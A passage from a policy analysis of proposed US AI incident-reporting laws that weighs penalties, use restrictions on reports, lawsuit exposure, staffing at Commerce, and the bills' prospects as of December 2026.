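The evidence that fear of punishment suppresses reports is good for voluntary reports and weaker for compulsory ones. Banks have to notify supervisors who can punish them, and they mostly do. But a developer that has to decide for itself whether an incident qualifies can resolve every doubt in its own favour, and a compulsory report can be accurate and still contain almost no information. So the fear probably affects borderline cases and the quality of reports more than it affects whether clear cases get reported.

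Whether the information is worth more than the penalties depends on the incident. After a theft of model weights, one frank report might save another developer from the same attack, while a $1 million fine would change little. But the threat of penalties also gives companies a reason to spend money on security before an incident. Some of the benefit Kesari found from notifying state attorneys general may have come from the threat of a lawsuit, which a use restriction would weaken.

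The weakest claim is that a restriction would reassure companies. Congress passed a similar protection in 2015, shielding companies from lawsuits for sharing technical details of attacks through a Homeland Security system. The department's inspector general found that the system had 304 participants in 2020 but only 135 in 2022. Protection evidently wasn't enough to make the system worth using. An American law also can't stop the EU's AI Office from fining a developer, or customers from leaving.

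Opponents of use restrictions mainly dispute the claim that officials can do without the report. They argue that a regulator can't correct a careless company if it isn't allowed to act on what it learns. Suppose a developer switches off its monitoring of large transfers to save money, a thief copies its weights as a result, and the developer reports all of this. Under Moran's bill, Commerce could warn other developers and help the FBI. The national security exception would probably let Commerce use the information to press for repairs, but it could "require corrective action" only to enforce the reporting duty. If a second thief took the next model in the same way six months later, the developer could report on time again and receive the same protection.

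A restriction that prevents all supervision goes too far, but that doesn't justify using every report as the basis for a fine. In aviation, for example, if a pilot reports an accidental violation to NASA within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration can still find that he broke the rules, but it won't fine him or suspend his licence. The protection doesn't apply to deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or to a pilot with another violation in the previous five years.

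An AI law could follow the same pattern. A developer that reported promptly and honestly would not face a fine based on its report. The regulator could still order it to turn the monitoring back on and check that it had. A developer that ignored the order would be liable for doing so and would have no protection if it lost another model through the same weakness.

Some companies would still hesitate to report, because rebuilding a security system can cost far more than a fine. But companies that stay silent to avoid necessary repairs are the ones that most need supervision. The law should penalize silence heavily, not promise companies that nobody will make them fix anything. Moran's $2 million a day would be a good start.

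### Fear of lawsuits

A company's lawyers worry about lawsuits as well as regulators. Once a developer has described in writing how it lost control of its model weights, anyone who sues it will want that document.

After its 2019 breach, Capital One hired the security firm Mandiant, through an outside law firm, to investigate. The bank argued that Mandiant's report was confidential because the bank had commissioned it to prepare for lawsuits. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing. The court was not persuaded that litigation was the report's main purpose, partly because the bank had given copies to about fifty employees, four regulators and an accountant. The bank later paid $190 million to settle the customers' claims.

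A developer's lawyers will remember that case when asked to approve a detailed report to Commerce. The FRONTIER Act would not protect a company that reports an incident, although it would make the licensed auditors immune from almost all lawsuits over the catastrophes they are supposed to help prevent. Moran's bill would keep the report itself out of court and preserve the confidentiality of legal advice.

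Even Moran's protection covers only documents that a company creates "for the sole purpose" of reporting. An engineer's timeline of the theft would help the company repair its systems as well as inform Commerce, so a court might let the other side have it. Companies may respond by keeping two sets of notes, or by asking engineers to write down as little as possible, which would make repairs harder.

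A use restriction would deny claimants only the company's summary of the evidence, while the access logs, e-mails and testimony would remain available. Trial lawyers could object that it takes evidence away from people harmed by a careless company, and that would be a serious problem if the restriction also covered the underlying facts. Because it doesn't, if the thief later used the model to attack a hospital, the patients could still prove that the developer had left its weights unprotected. One drawback of the restriction is that they would have to assemble the proof themselves, which is slow and expensive.

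The risk of lawsuits is also smaller after the example theft than after a typical data breach, because no customer has lost personal data and nobody is hurt. Investors or business partners might sue, but customers would have no claim like the one they brought against Capital One. Protection from lawsuits matters more for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the developer's own model harms someone who could claim compensation.

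### Who at Commerce would read the reports?

The FRONTIER Act depends on a new official but does little to establish the post. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Under Secretary for AI Security would write the rules, receive incident reports and registrations, and license the auditors. The bill creates this post in one sentence of its definitions, under which the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary. It has no section setting up an office, no minimum number of staff, and no requirement that any of them understand AI or computer security.

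The bill also provides no money for reading reports. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them, whereas New York's AI office can charge developers for its costs more generally. Congress could fund the federal office through the ordinary budget, but would have to do so every year, and CISA's losses in 2025 show how quickly a cybersecurity agency can shrink.

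The bill's lack of detail may also create a legal problem. The Constitution requires the president to nominate, and the Senate to confirm, the government's principal officers. Congress can let a department head appoint lesser ones. A developer facing a fine could argue that the Under Secretary, who writes rules for a whole industry, is too powerful for the Secretary to appoint alone. The argument would probably fail if the Secretary could dismiss the Under Secretary and overrule her decisions, since the Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement for a health panel in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025). But the bill doesn't say whether the Secretary could do either, and a court case would give developers an excuse to delay.

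The private auditors would supply some of the missing expertise, but not immediately. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have to hire an auditor within a year of the first suitable one being licensed. Nobody knows how many firms could do this work while staying independent of the AI industry. The bill seems designed with this concern in mind, because it would require the Government Accountability Office to report on the issue every year.

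Moran's bill creates no new office. It gives the work to the Secretary, who may coordinate with other agencies. The lack of a new office may matter less than it seems, because Commerce already has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models under agreements with developers, and an export-control bureau, which has its own investigators and took part in the Ding case. Between them, their staff know something about both models and theft. But neither office exists to answer urgent calls outside business hours, and the two bills don't require anyone to do so.

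CISA is used to handling emergencies and helping victims, but its staff know less about frontier models, and it would have to find the AI reports among all the others. It might work for CISA's existing emergency desk to take the first call and alert Commerce and the FBI at once. The 2022 Act already provides for this kind of sharing, but its 24-hour limit would be too long.

### The bills in December 2026

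Neither bill is likely to become law in its original form. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July, the day its sponsors introduced it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

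Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found it unclear what form AI legislation would take. Trahan's prospects have probably improved, because she is a Democrat on one of the committees that would handle the bill. Moran will be in the minority, though Democrats could adopt his ideas.

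On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The original would have stopped states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations on developers, and her office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets in its July summary. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the new version would instead set a minimum, leaving more protective state laws in force.

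Moran's bill would stop a state from using information that a developer had submitted to Commerce, but not information submitted to the state itself. If New York kept its own reporting duty, a developer would have to send the state a separate report of the same incident, and the state could use that report against the company. The developer's lawyers would then write both reports as if a prosecutor were going to read them. For a federal use restriction to work, Congress would have to extend it to state reports of the same incident or let developers satisfy the state duty by filing once with Commerce.
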